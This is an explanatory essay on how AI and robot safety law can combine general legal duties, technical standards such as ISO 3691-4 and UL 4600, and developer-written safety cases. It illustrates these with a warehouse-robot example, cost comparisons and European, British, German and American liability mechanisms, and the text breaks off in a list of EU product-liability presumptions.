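# How law can use AI safety standards to support individual safety cases while the standards are revised

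## What a standard, a safety case and a legal duty each do

A law on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) can list the technical features and test results that every product must have. Alternatively, it can state only a required result, such as not exposing people to unreasonable risk, and require each developer to show that its own product achieves it. Engineers call the document that shows this a safety case. It sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation engineers already use safety cases. Several leading AI developers now refer to them in their risk policies, although the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes adoption as limited and the method's suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

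A law that takes this route relies on three texts, each written by different people. Legislators write the general duty, a legal obligation that states a result and leaves the means open, unlike a fixed requirement, which names the feature, test or number that a product must meet. Committees of experts, usually convened by a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write the standards, which are published documents of technical or management requirements. Standards describe good practice or good evidence for a whole class of products. The developer writes the safety case, which covers one product.

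A legal duty, a standard and a safety case are each insufficient alone. A legal duty to avoid "unreasonable risk" does not give engineers a test they can run. A standard can provide tests, but the committee writes them before it has seen the product. A safety case covers the actual product, but its author has an interest in selling that product.

### The parts of a safety case

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a Ministry of Defence standard's definition of a safety case, which requires a compelling, comprehensible and valid argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Practitioners divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is an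 artefact that establishes facts people can trust, such as a set of test results, and the argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. A safety case must also include the context of use, which covers the place, the users, the speed, the software version and any other conditions that must hold for the argument to stay valid. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly otherwise.

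The argument is the part of a safety case that authors most easily leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect them. That reasoning matters because much of the evidence about AI consists of testers' failed attempts to make a system do harm. AISI points out that a failed attempt supports a claim of safety only if the developer can also argue that the testers were capable and had good reason to try hard.

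A safety case must also address outcomes. Buhl and colleagues give "the system design adheres to safety standards" as an example of a statement that falls short, because it describes the product's design but doesn't establish whether anyone will get hurt. A developer can therefore cite compliance with a standard as evidence in a safety case, but still has to explain why a compliant product is safe in the particular use. For road vehicles, engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) makes explicit that the argument therefore has to address the risk that remains after every protective measure.

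### Kinds of standard

Standards support a safety case in different ways, depending on what they regulate. *Types of standards*, a glossary from the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN), defines a product standard as one that sets requirements a product must fulfil to be fit for its purpose. A testing standard covers test methods, including sampling and the order of tests, and a process standard sets requirements for a process. ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, is a product standard. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and still build a dangerous truck, because that standard contains no requirement about brakes.

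Other standards cover the content of safety cases. UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, applies to autonomous products such as self-driving cars. Its topics include risk analysis, testing, data integrity and how to construct the safety case. It contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. The *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describe it as an umbrella for other standards, none of which it makes compulsory.

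ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies the structure and vocabulary of assurance cases, which include safety cases, but sets no requirements for the quality of their contents, according to SFS's catalogue entry *IEEE 15026-2-2022* (2022). An auditor could therefore confirm that a document fully complies with the standard without learning whether the product is safe.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a statute forbids employers from exposing workers to unreasonable risk from mobile robots. To make compliance easier to check, a regulator adds a fixed requirement that a robot relying on learned vision must detect a person 10 metres away in at least 99.9 percent of approaches.

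The number makes sense for a fast robot. ISO 13855, a standard on where to place protective devices around machinery, contains a formula for the distance a device needs:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the point of detection and the hazard, K is the speed at which a person approaches (1.6 metres per second for someone walking), T is the total time the system needs to stop, and C is an allowance for how far a body can intrude before the device reacts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that when the hazard is a moving robot, the robot also closes part of the gap, so the sum should include the distance it travels.

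Suppose a robot drives at 2.5 metres per second, needs half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 1.25 metres before the brakes act and 3.1 metres while braking, or about 4.4 metres in 3 seconds. A person walking toward it covers 4.8 metres in that time. Leaving C aside, the robot therefore has to detect the person 9.2 metres away, so the 10-metre rule leaves a margin of about 0.8 metres.

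A second robot has the same brakes and reaction time but drives at 0.8 metres per second. It stops within 0.7 metres and 1.3 seconds, during which a walking person covers 2.1 metres, so it needs 2.8 metres of warning. It fails the rule because its cheaper camera detects only 97 percent of people at 10 metres. But in 3,000 staged approaches, the camera has detected every person by the time they were 4 metres away, which gives this robot a wider margin than the fast one.

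The slow robot is safer when a worker steps out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead and stands still. It can stop in time, but the fast robot cannot because it needs 4.4 metres. Detection at 10 metres would not prevent this accident, because the rack hides the worker until the robot is 1 metre away.

Under the general duty alone, the maker of the slow robot could write a short safety case. Its claim is that the robot does not expose workers to unreasonable risk of being struck. The context is an indoor warehouse with trained staff, level floors, lighting above a stated minimum, a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and one named version of the vision software. The argument has four steps.

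| Step in the argument | The maker's evidence | What a standard would add |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can stop in time for anyone it detects at 4 metres | Measured stops at full load, with worn brakes | The walking speed to assume; how to measure a stop |
| The camera detects people by 4 metres | 3,000 staged approaches without a miss | Which postures, clothing and lighting to test, and how many trials |
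| A person who appears closer than that suffers no serious injury | Stopping distance of 0.7 metres; a bumper that cuts power; measured impact force | Limits on impact force; how dependable bumper and brakes must be |
| The results stay true in service | A locked software version, an incident log, new tests after every change | A process for managing changes and reporting incidents |

Without the right-hand column, the maker would have to justify 1.6 metres per second from scratch, and the next maker might assume a slower pedestrian. The standard can also settle how much testing is enough. For example, 3,000 independent trials without a failure support a miss rate below one in a thousand at 95 percent confidence, but only for people like those in the trials. Someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable, because no entry in the column settles that.

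The last row is the hardest to apply to AI. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications run on another company's model, which the supplier may update without notice, so the application's maker cannot count on keeping the configuration it tested.

Real standards for such machines are less crude than the 10-metre rule. The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 requires a driverless truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, according to the testing company TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021). The earlier European standard required only a signal that enabled the brakes to stop the truck, so an assessor must now examine detection and braking together. In a marked hazard zone with enough clearance, the new standard also allows a truck to drive with its person detection muted if it keeps to 0.3 metres per second.

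Still, the standard does not cover every situation. TÜV Rheinland lists people who step sideways into a truck's path as out of scope, and the scope that DIN, the German standards institute, gives for the revised edition excludes places open to people without specific training or instruction. A maker who wants to run the slow robot in a shop full of customers would have to argue those points without the standard's support.

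Standards also leave a gap for learned vision. In field tests of a park-cleaning robot, reported in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), the camera detected most of the test objects but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. Because the camera had no safety rating, the testers could not count its collision avoidance as a safety function and relied on the bumper. The tests also show why a safety case should cover the context of use. The robot's target speed was 0.3 metres per second when it drove itself, but under remote control it went faster and hit with more than the acceptable force. A technical specification on AI within safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists its first part as a project. The part with worked examples was a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence*,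 an entry on the Serbian standards institute's website. Until such a document exists, the safety case has to rely more on the maker's own argument.

The four rows also understate the work a safety case takes. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians. The brake was built to run only on rural roads in a simulator. The team followed a University of York method that prescribes 34 items of evidence. They required the camera to identify any pedestrian whom the car would hit within four seconds, and checked that threshold against braking distances at different speeds, much as in the warehouse calculation.

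Their targets allowed the camera to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. The system processes at least ten images a second, so this rate is less alarming than it would be if the system looked only once. A companion target also required that, in 99 percent of five-image sequences, it miss each pedestrian in at most one image. If a regulator copied the 7 percent limit into a rule without the frame rate, the limit would be close to meaningless.

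### What to make binding, and how the rest can change

The fixed requirement is easier to check. An inspector can test the 10-metre rule with a tape measure and a test dummy, whereas the safety case needs a reviewer who can judge sampling, brakes and software. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Safety Cases* that regulators turn guidelines for AI safety cases into fixed requirements as far as possible, because these are more objective and make developers easier to hold to account. They cite aviation, where a navigation system must estimate an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles at a specified reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that a safety case changes throughout a system's life and belongs to a flexible style of regulation, so turning it into fixed rules defeats its purpose. They also acknowledge the opposite danger of "paper safety", safety engineers'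 term for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision.

Clymer and colleagues themselves offer a way to narrow the disagreement, which is for regulators to state openly the safety argument behind each fixed requirement. The 10-metre rule, for example, rests on an argument about a robot that moves at 2.5 metres per second. If a regulator records the distance but not the speed, it can't tell when the rule no longer makes sense.

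Lawmakers must decide whether to make the result, the number, the duty to write a safety case, or some mixture of these binding. They also need a way to let everything else change as engineers learn more, without leaving developers unsure what the law requires today. The first decision depends partly on what it costs to write rules in advance and to judge individual cases later.

Both questions are more pressing for AI because the models, and the tests that are informative about them, change so quickly. In March 2024 Clymer and colleagues rated tests for dangerous capabilities as a practical and potentially strong basis for a safety case, since a model too weak to do the harm is safe. One of their sample tests was whether a model could find authentication vulnerabilities when given a list of relevant information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports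 that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The developer of such a model can no longer argue that it lacks this ability and has to argue from safeguards, which requires different evidence. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. By comparison, DIN's *Industrial trucks* (2026) records that the revision of ISO 3691-4 became a DIN project in December 2023 and reached public comment with a draft dated June 2026, thirty months in which anything that doubles every four months grows more than a hundredfold.

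## Choosing between fixed requirements and case-by-case justification

Whether it is cheaper to write a detailed law in advance or to judge cases later depends largely on how many cases there will be. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) builds an economic analysis on this point. It contrasts "rules", whose content lawmakers settle before anyone acts, with "standards", whose content a court or official settles afterwards. "Standards" here means general duties such as reasonable care, not published documents like ISO 3691-4.

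### When a fixed requirement repays the cost of writing it

A fixed requirement is expensive to write because its authors have to study the problem and commit to an answer. A general duty may take only a sentence, but every developer then has to work out what it means for its own product, and a regulator or court has to check the result. The fixed requirement is therefore cheaper overall if people apply it often enough:

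W − D < n × (d − r)

W is the cost of writing the fixed requirement, and D is the cost of writing the general duty. There are n products. Judging one product costs d under the duty and r under the requirement, including the developer's own work. The left side is the extra cost of writing the requirement, and the right side is the saving on judging all the products.

Products change, so regulators also have to rewrite fixed requirements. If they do this k times at a cost of R each, the condition becomes:

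W − D + k × R < n × (d − r)

A general duty rarely needs rewriting, because words like "unreasonable risk" also cover hazards that nobody had thought of when the law passed.

In an invented example, manufacturers bring out 400 models of warehouse robot over ten years, all of which drive, see and brake in much the same way. A fixed requirement costs $3 million to write and needs two revisions at $1 million each, while a general duty costs $200,000 to write. Testing a model against the requirement costs $20,000, whereas writing and reviewing a safety case costs $150,000. The requirement therefore costs $4.8 million more to write and revise but saves $130,000 per model. It would pay for itself after 37 models and save $52 million on assessment across all 400.

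Now suppose that a handful of developers release 18 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, over three years. Experts disagree about which tests matter, so the fixed requirement costs $10 million to write, against $500,000 for the general duty. It goes out of date every six months and has to be rewritten five times, at $4 million each time. Checking a model against the requirement costs $500,000, while a safety case costs $2 million to write and review. Six of the models are so unusual that each needs an individual exemption, which costs as much as a safety case. The fixed requirement therefore saves $1.5 million on each of the other 12 models, or $18 million in total, but it costs $29.5 million more to write and update, so the general duty is $11.5 million cheaper overall.

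In this example, the pace of change matters more than the small number of models. If the requirement needed only one rewrite in three years, its extra writing costs would fall to $13.5 million, and it would be cheaper even with 12 models.

These sums leave out the harm from a wrong decision, which for a frontier model could be far larger than every other figure. They also leave out how people respond to uncertainty about the law. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as lawmakers intended if they can find out cheaply, in advance, what the law requires. That favours fixed requirements over duties that a court interprets only after an accident. A regulator who reviews safety cases before release can reduce this disadvantage of case-by-case justification, because the developer gets an answer while it can still change the product.

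Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed that content is. The 10-metre rule for warehouse robots ignored speed, but a regulator could replace it with a formula that includes speed, like the one in ISO 13855. The formula would still be a fixed requirement, and the slow robot would pass. Regulators can write such a formula because engineers understand how the robots stop. Nobody has a comparable formula for converting a language model's test scores into a probability of disaster.

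### Regulating how a company manages risk

A third option for lawmakers is to regulate how a company looks for risks and controls them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies regulation by the stage of a company's work at which it applies. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or methods. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on emissions, and lets the company choose the method. Management-based regulation requires the company to plan, typically by identifying hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and correcting failures.

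Prescribing technology works if companies operate alike and their methods change slowly, and requiring a result works if the government can measure it cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation, which requires companies to plan how they will manage their own risks, where companies vary and results are hard to measure, because companies then know far more about their risks than officials do. The government still needs a general idea of what it wants to achieve and a way to check the plans.

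Food safety is one example. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. In the late 1990s the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to use a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). Each plant maps its process, identifies the points where it can control contamination and sets a limit for each. It then monitors those points and corrects the process when a measurement exceeds the limit.

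Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Developers change their methods constantly, and a regulator can't measure how often a model contributes to a catastrophe without waiting for one. A duty to write a safety case resembles management-based regulation because it makes the developer analyse its own hazards, but a sound process alone doesn't satisfy the duty.

Coglianese and Lazer also show how a planning requirement can backfire. Suppose a company sees a 10 percent chance that a planning exercise will reveal a way to gain $1 million. The exercise is worth $100,000 on average, so the company goes ahead if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the exercise will reveal a problem that the regulator will make the company fix at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the company would rather not do it. An AI developer that has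 to fix every danger it discovers has a similar reason to test less. The law therefore has to require developers to look for dangers as well as fix them, and regulators have to be able to tell a serious search from a token one.

Food regulators struggled to do this. In 2000 and 2001 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, including 42 with an incomplete hazard analysis. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could check only whether staff followed the plan and lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Even so, *Salmonella* became about 10 to 60 percent less common after the change, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer caution that such before-and-after figures don't control for other causes, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the planning.

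### The arguments about frontier AI

Buhl and colleagues conclude that regulators should use safety cases to assess whether deploying a frontier model poses unacceptable risk. They list six conditions that favour safety cases over precise rules:

- experts cannot say with confidence which precautions work
- rules are slow to change once in force
- developers know much more than regulators
- the activity is highly dangerous
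- the law covers few developers
- those developers can afford the cost

They expect most of these to hold for frontier AI, but they rate high risk as only "possible" because experts disagree about how dangerous the models are.

The small number of developers also affects how much checking a regulator can do. Coglianese and Lazer report that Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the American regulator, which had fewer resources, checked them only afterwards. A regulator with six frontier models to consider each year could plausibly review every one before release.

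Buhl and colleagues find advantages in both approaches. Safety cases let developers choose the methods that suit a new system and give them a reason to invent better ones, while fixed requirements give them little reason to do more than the text demands. But rules are usually public and short enough for outsiders to read, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Officials also apply rules more consistently. Developers usually spend less on showing that they comply with a rule and are more certain of their legal position, although a badly drafted rule can make them pay for pointless precautions.

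It is less clear which approach companies can manipulate more easily. Rules may contain loopholes, and companies can lobby the people who write them, but a sympathetic reviewer may accept a weak safety case. Buhl and colleagues add that a regulator who never has to specify good practice may come to depend on the industry's knowledge.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) place laws on a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules that prescribe a particular testing protocol. They recommend that lawmakers start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and urgently build up regulators' capacity. They expect that the law should become more rule-based over time.

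This advice rests on seven assumptions. The risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and many safety practices are still new. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and information, but they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. The last assumption is that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

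The assumptions also suggest when to shift to fixed requirements. Once experts agree on how to test for a particular danger, and regulators know enough to specify the test, there is much less reason to leave the choice of test open. The shift can happen one requirement at a time, since Schuett and colleagues expect the right level of detail to differ between requirements.

The assumption about regulators' judgement looks the weakest. The meat inspectors could check routine compliance but couldn't evaluate a plan's design. Reviewing a safety case is closer to evaluating a design, and researchers have similar doubts about whether reviewers can do it.

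The history of other industries also complicates the proposed direction. Schuett and colleagues themselves note that American nuclear regulation started with rules and moved towards principles. Buhl and colleagues trace safety cases to a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, after which critics argued that design rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of the whole system. This experience supports fixed requirements for hazards that engineers understand well, but developers still need to look for other hazards.

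Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Regulators could use safety cases for the most capable models to identify good practices, then turn those practices into precise rules for later models of similar capability. Developers at the frontier would continue to write safety cases, while companies behind it would follow rules that cost less to comply with. This fits Kaplow's analysis, because more companies build models behind the frontier and the practices have had time to become established.

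### What fixed requirements do better

A fixed requirement makes it easier to treat companies alike. Without one, if two developers submit safety cases for similar models, the one with more staff or a more lenient reviewer may get a better result. A fixed requirement also lets journalists, competitors and the public check whether a company complied and, if not, whether the regulator acted.

Fixed requirements also help regulators keep track of violations. American meat inspectors did not consistently record repeat violations, partly because their department had no uniform criteria for identifying them. Coglianese and Lazer say this was difficult partly because each violation of a plant's own plan depends on its context. When two plants break the same fixed requirement, an inspector can record both violations in the same way.

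Fixed requirements are also harder to argue around. A developer usually knows better than the regulator what a safeguard would cost, so it can exaggerate the expense when arguing that further protection would be unreasonable. Coglianese and Lazer warn that an inspector who has grown too close to a company can interpret a vague word like "appropriate" in the company's favor.

These benefits depend on somebody finishing the detailed text, and the European bodies writing standards for high-risk AI missed their deadlines. American food regulators tried to provide some certainty without fixing every requirement by keeping the binding rules general and publishing detailed guidance alongside them. A fish processor may use measures other than those in the guidance if it establishes scientifically that they are adequate. Coglianese and Lazer note the risk that companies will treat such guidance as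 binding and lose the flexibility the law gives them.

In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, the law professor Yoo (2026) recommends keeping technical detail out of legislation and putting it in voluntary standards, with different ones for industries such as health care and finance. A broad range of interested parties would develop the standards together and could update them as the technology changes. Each standard should cover performance, disclosure of training data, validation methods, protection against attacks and acceptable risk. Yoo endorses judging acceptable risk against what would happen without the AI. For a self-driving car, the comparison would be with a competent licensed driver, rather than a world without road deaths.

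Yoo expects companies to want such standards because several firms usually contribute to one AI product. A company that builds medical software on another firm's model needs to know how that model behaves, especially since the supplier of the final product bears most of the liability.

This incentive is strong when the customer suffers the harm and can identify the cause. It is weaker when the harm falls on strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a model helped to carry out. It is also weaker when the cause is hard to trace. Coglianese and Lazer point out that investigators often can't trace food contamination to a particular plant, so food companies invest too little in safety. Yoo acknowledges that voluntary standards are vulnerable to industry capture and races to the bottom, but replies that government rules have the same weaknesses. However, a government rule binds even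 a company that would prefer to follow no standard. Yoo's proposal is therefore more convincing about who should write the technical detail than about how to make a reluctant developer follow it.

### Which matters to fix now

A single law can contain both fixed requirements and general duties, so lawmakers can choose between them for each issue. A fixed requirement makes sense now if all developers need much the same rule, the rule will stay right for longer than it takes to revise the law, and an inspector can check compliance without having to judge an argument.

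| Matter | Same answer for all? | Outlasts a revision? | Checkable without judging an argument? | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fixed requirement |
| Whether to test for dangerous capabilities before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fixed requirement |
| Detection distance for similar warehouse robots | Yes, as a formula | Yes | Yes | Fixed requirement |
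| Test score below which a frontier model counts as harmless | No | No | Yes | Safety case |
| Whether a model's safeguards are strong enough | No | No | No | Safety case |
| Highest tolerable chance of a mass-casualty event | Yes | Yes | No | Number in the law, safety case to show that the model meets it |

A deadline for reporting serious incidents works well as a fixed requirement. A regulator needs prompt reports whatever the model's design, and the dates on the documents show whether the developer complied. The exact number of days matters less than whether every developer knows it. The definition of a serious incident is harder to set in advance, because new models may fail in new ways. Lawmakers could list the obvious cases and add a general description to cover the rest.

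As an example of a possible rule, Schuett and colleagues give a requirement to evaluate frontier systems for dangerous capabilities before release. This requirement could last for years because it doesn't name a particular test. But a developer could comply by running a weak test, so the safety case still has to defend the choice of test.

A fixed passing score would go out of date much sooner, because users can make a model more capable after release by finding better prompts or connecting it to other software. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows a margin for a year of such improvements, and they require a new safety case once the model exceeds that margin.

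The same sketch treats a risk as unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. That limit is as precise as a speed limit, but no instrument can measure the risk. The developer has to estimate it from test results, expert opinion and assumptions about attackers, and a regulator enforcing the limit has to judge whether the estimate is sound.

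## How a law can give weight to a standard without making it the only way to comply

Lawmakers who choose a general duty over a fixed requirement can still use a published standard to make compliance easier to prove. They then have to decide what a developer gains by following the standard and what it risks by departing from it. Existing laws and proposals settle this in five main ways.

Suppose a standards body publishes the 10-metre rule for warehouse robots as a voluntary test. The slow robot fails it, but its maker has a safety case showing that the camera detects people by the time they are 4 metres away, which leaves the robot enough room to stop. How much that safety case helps the maker depends on how the law refers to the test.

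### Presumption of conformity

EU product laws usually state essential requirements in broad terms and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a product meets such a standard, authorities presume it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) traces this approach to a 1985 reform, which the EU revised in 2008, and counts 529 entries on the list of harmonised standards for machinery alone. Article 40 of the AI Act applies the same presumption to high-risk AI systems.

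A maker that follows the standard only has to show that its product meets it. If an authority still considers the product dangerous, the authority then has to produce evidence that the product fails the standard or the legal requirement itself.

The maker of the slow robot gets no presumption in its favour, but the law doesn't presume the robot is unsafe either. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the maker can show in its technical documentation that the robot meets the essential requirements another way. A safety case is a good way to show this.

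The presumption covers only the hazards that the standard addresses. A robot that passes a detection test could still have a battery that catches fire. The standard also has to be on the official list. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, was not harmonised when Becker and colleagues wrote, but engineers often relied on it where no harmonised standard applied. A maker could cite it as evidence of sound engineering, but authorities did not have to presume that the product complied with the law.

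Departing from a harmonised standard can also mean a more expensive assessment. Under the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, makers of certain dangerous machines may assess them in-house if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must involve an outside body. In 2021, the European Commission proposed a new machinery law that removed the in-house option for AI components that perform safety functions, because there was so little experience with them. If every maker needs an outside assessment, a maker who relies on a safety case loses less by departing from the standard.

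### Approved codes of practice

British workplace law puts more pressure on those who depart from the recommended method. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* places general duties on employers and on those who supply equipment for work. Most of these duties require them to do what is "reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, can approve codes of practice that give practical guidance on these duties.

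Under section 16, the HSE can write a code itself or approve all or part of someone else's document, so it could approve one test from a longer technical standard. It must first consult other government bodies and get a minister's consent. It then issues a written notice that identifies the code, the legal provisions it covers and the date approval takes effect. These steps give a privately written document some public scrutiny before it affects anyone's legal position.

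Section 17 sets out what happens in court. Failing to observe a code does not in itself make anyone liable, in either civil or criminal proceedings. In a criminal trial, however, a departure from the code changes what each side has to prove:

1. The prosecution alleges a breach of a duty for which an approved code existed at the time.
2. The court admits as evidence any part of the code that appears relevant.
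3. If the prosecution proves that the defendant did not observe that part, the court takes the matter it concerns as proved.
4. The defendant can avoid this result by satisfying the court that it met the duty in some other way.

Suppose the HSE approves the 10-metre test, and prosecutors charge a company that uses the slow robots. They can prove that the robots fail the test by showing that the camera misses 3 percent of people at 10 metres. The company can use the safety case in its defence, but it has to persuade the court that detecting people at 4 metres is enough. Under the EU presumption, by contrast, failing the test would prove nothing about whether the robot met the legal requirement.

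The Act contains no matching rule that following the code proves compliance. Prosecutors can also bring a case without showing that the defendant departed from a code. Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability* summarises a ruling on sections 2 and 3, which set employers' general duties to workers and to others. The prosecution had to prove only that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, without identifying specific breaches. Under section 40, the employer then has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Following the code would help the employer prove this, but only for hazards the code covers.

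This arrangement allows safety cases and makes the party that knows most about the product justify any departure from the code. But a cautious company may follow an outdated code rather than defend a better method in a criminal court. That would be a serious drawback for AI, where a code could become outdated within months.

### Duties to meet the "state of the art"

Lawmakers can also require developers to keep up with technical progress without approving any particular document. German law distinguishes three levels of this duty, which the Federal Constitutional Court explained in 1978 in a case about a fast-breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar:

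- **Generally accepted rules of technology** are methods that most practitioners accept and have tried in practice. A court can identify them by finding out what the profession generally thinks, but the law then trails behind new developments.
- **State of the art** includes more advanced methods that the profession has not yet generally accepted. Courts and officials have to engage with disagreements among engineers to decide what it requires.
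- **State of science and technology** requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If nobody can yet build them, the authority may not license the plant.

For example, suppose most warehouse robots use a laser scanner and a bumper, which would meet the generally accepted rules. If one manufacturer proves in trials that a thermal camera detects people whom the scanner misses, a duty to meet the state of the art could require thermal cameras before most competitors have adopted them. Now suppose researchers find that no available sensor reliably detects a person lying on the floor. Under the strictest level, an authority could refuse to allow the robots anywhere people might lie down until someone solves the problem.

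Becker and colleagues note that German law counts following standards in a manufacturer's favor when courts assess liability. How much this helps depends on the level of technical practice the law requires, such as generally accepted methods or the most advanced ones. Committees usually write standards slowly and by consensus, so a standard is better evidence of what the profession accepts than of the most advanced methods. Standards bodies also publish specifications that need only their authors' agreement. These can reflect recent research sooner, but they are weaker evidence of what most engineers accept.

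A state-of-the-art clause doesn't settle who has to prove compliance. A company applying for a licence normally has to make its own case, but in a lawsuit the burden of proof depends on the type of claim. A developer can depart from a standard if its safety case shows that its methods reach the required level. Even a developer that follows the standard may need a safety case to show that the standard still reflects the state of the art.

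In the Kalkar case, the court upheld the open wording of Germany's nuclear law because it allowed protection to keep pace with knowledge. The level a law chooses would matter a great deal for frontier AI. Few generally accepted methods exist to measure developers against, so a duty to follow accepted rules might require very little. The strictest level could stop a release if scientists identified a serious danger that no known safeguard could control. A law that used "state of the art" without defining it would leave judges to choose between very different duties.

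### Reasonable care in negligence claims

In a negligence claim against an AI developer, the injured person normally has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Either side can use a standard as evidence. The injured person can point to a precaution in the standard that the developer did not take, and the developer can show that it did what experts recommended.

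Courts can give some legal weight even to a standard that no statute mentions. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts could use voluntary documents, such as the AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to judge whether an AI developer took reasonable care. Courts often consider customs and standards, but reasonable care may require more than common practice.

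The best-known example is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank coal barges that two tugs were towing. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Reliable receivers were cheap compared with the loss they could prevent, but tug owners did not generally supply them at the time. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt new equipment and that courts have the final word on what care requires.

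Hand later expressed this comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability, P is the size of that reduction. Courts rarely do the calculation, but the formula shows why following a standard isn't always enough.

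Suppose, with invented figures, that a better camera costs $2,000 over a robot's life and a serious injury causes a loss of $5 million. On the fast robot, the camera would cut the chance of such an injury from 10 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The expected saving is $4,000 (0.0008 × $5 million), so the maker should fit the camera even if no standard requires it and no competitor uses it. On the slow robot, the camera would cut the chance by only 1 in 100,000, for an expected saving of $50. This supports the maker's decision to depart from the 10-metre test.

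A safety case can supply the evidence for these estimates. This works less well for frontier models, because experts disagree widely about the probability of harm. A court would probably look instead at whether the developer investigated warnings and used the safeguards available. Under *Hooper*, the developer couldn't defend weak safeguards simply by showing that its competitors' were equally weak.

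### Defective products under the new EU directive

Negligence depends on how careful the developer was. But under strict product liability, a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution must still pay for the harm its defective product causes. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly extends this liability to software, including AI systems. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

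Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany promulgated its act on 27 October, while Austria still had only a ministerial draft on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

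A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, relevant safety requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after sale. In the recitals, which explain the articles, the Council of the European Union adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

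The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to provide
- the injured person shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred
- the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use

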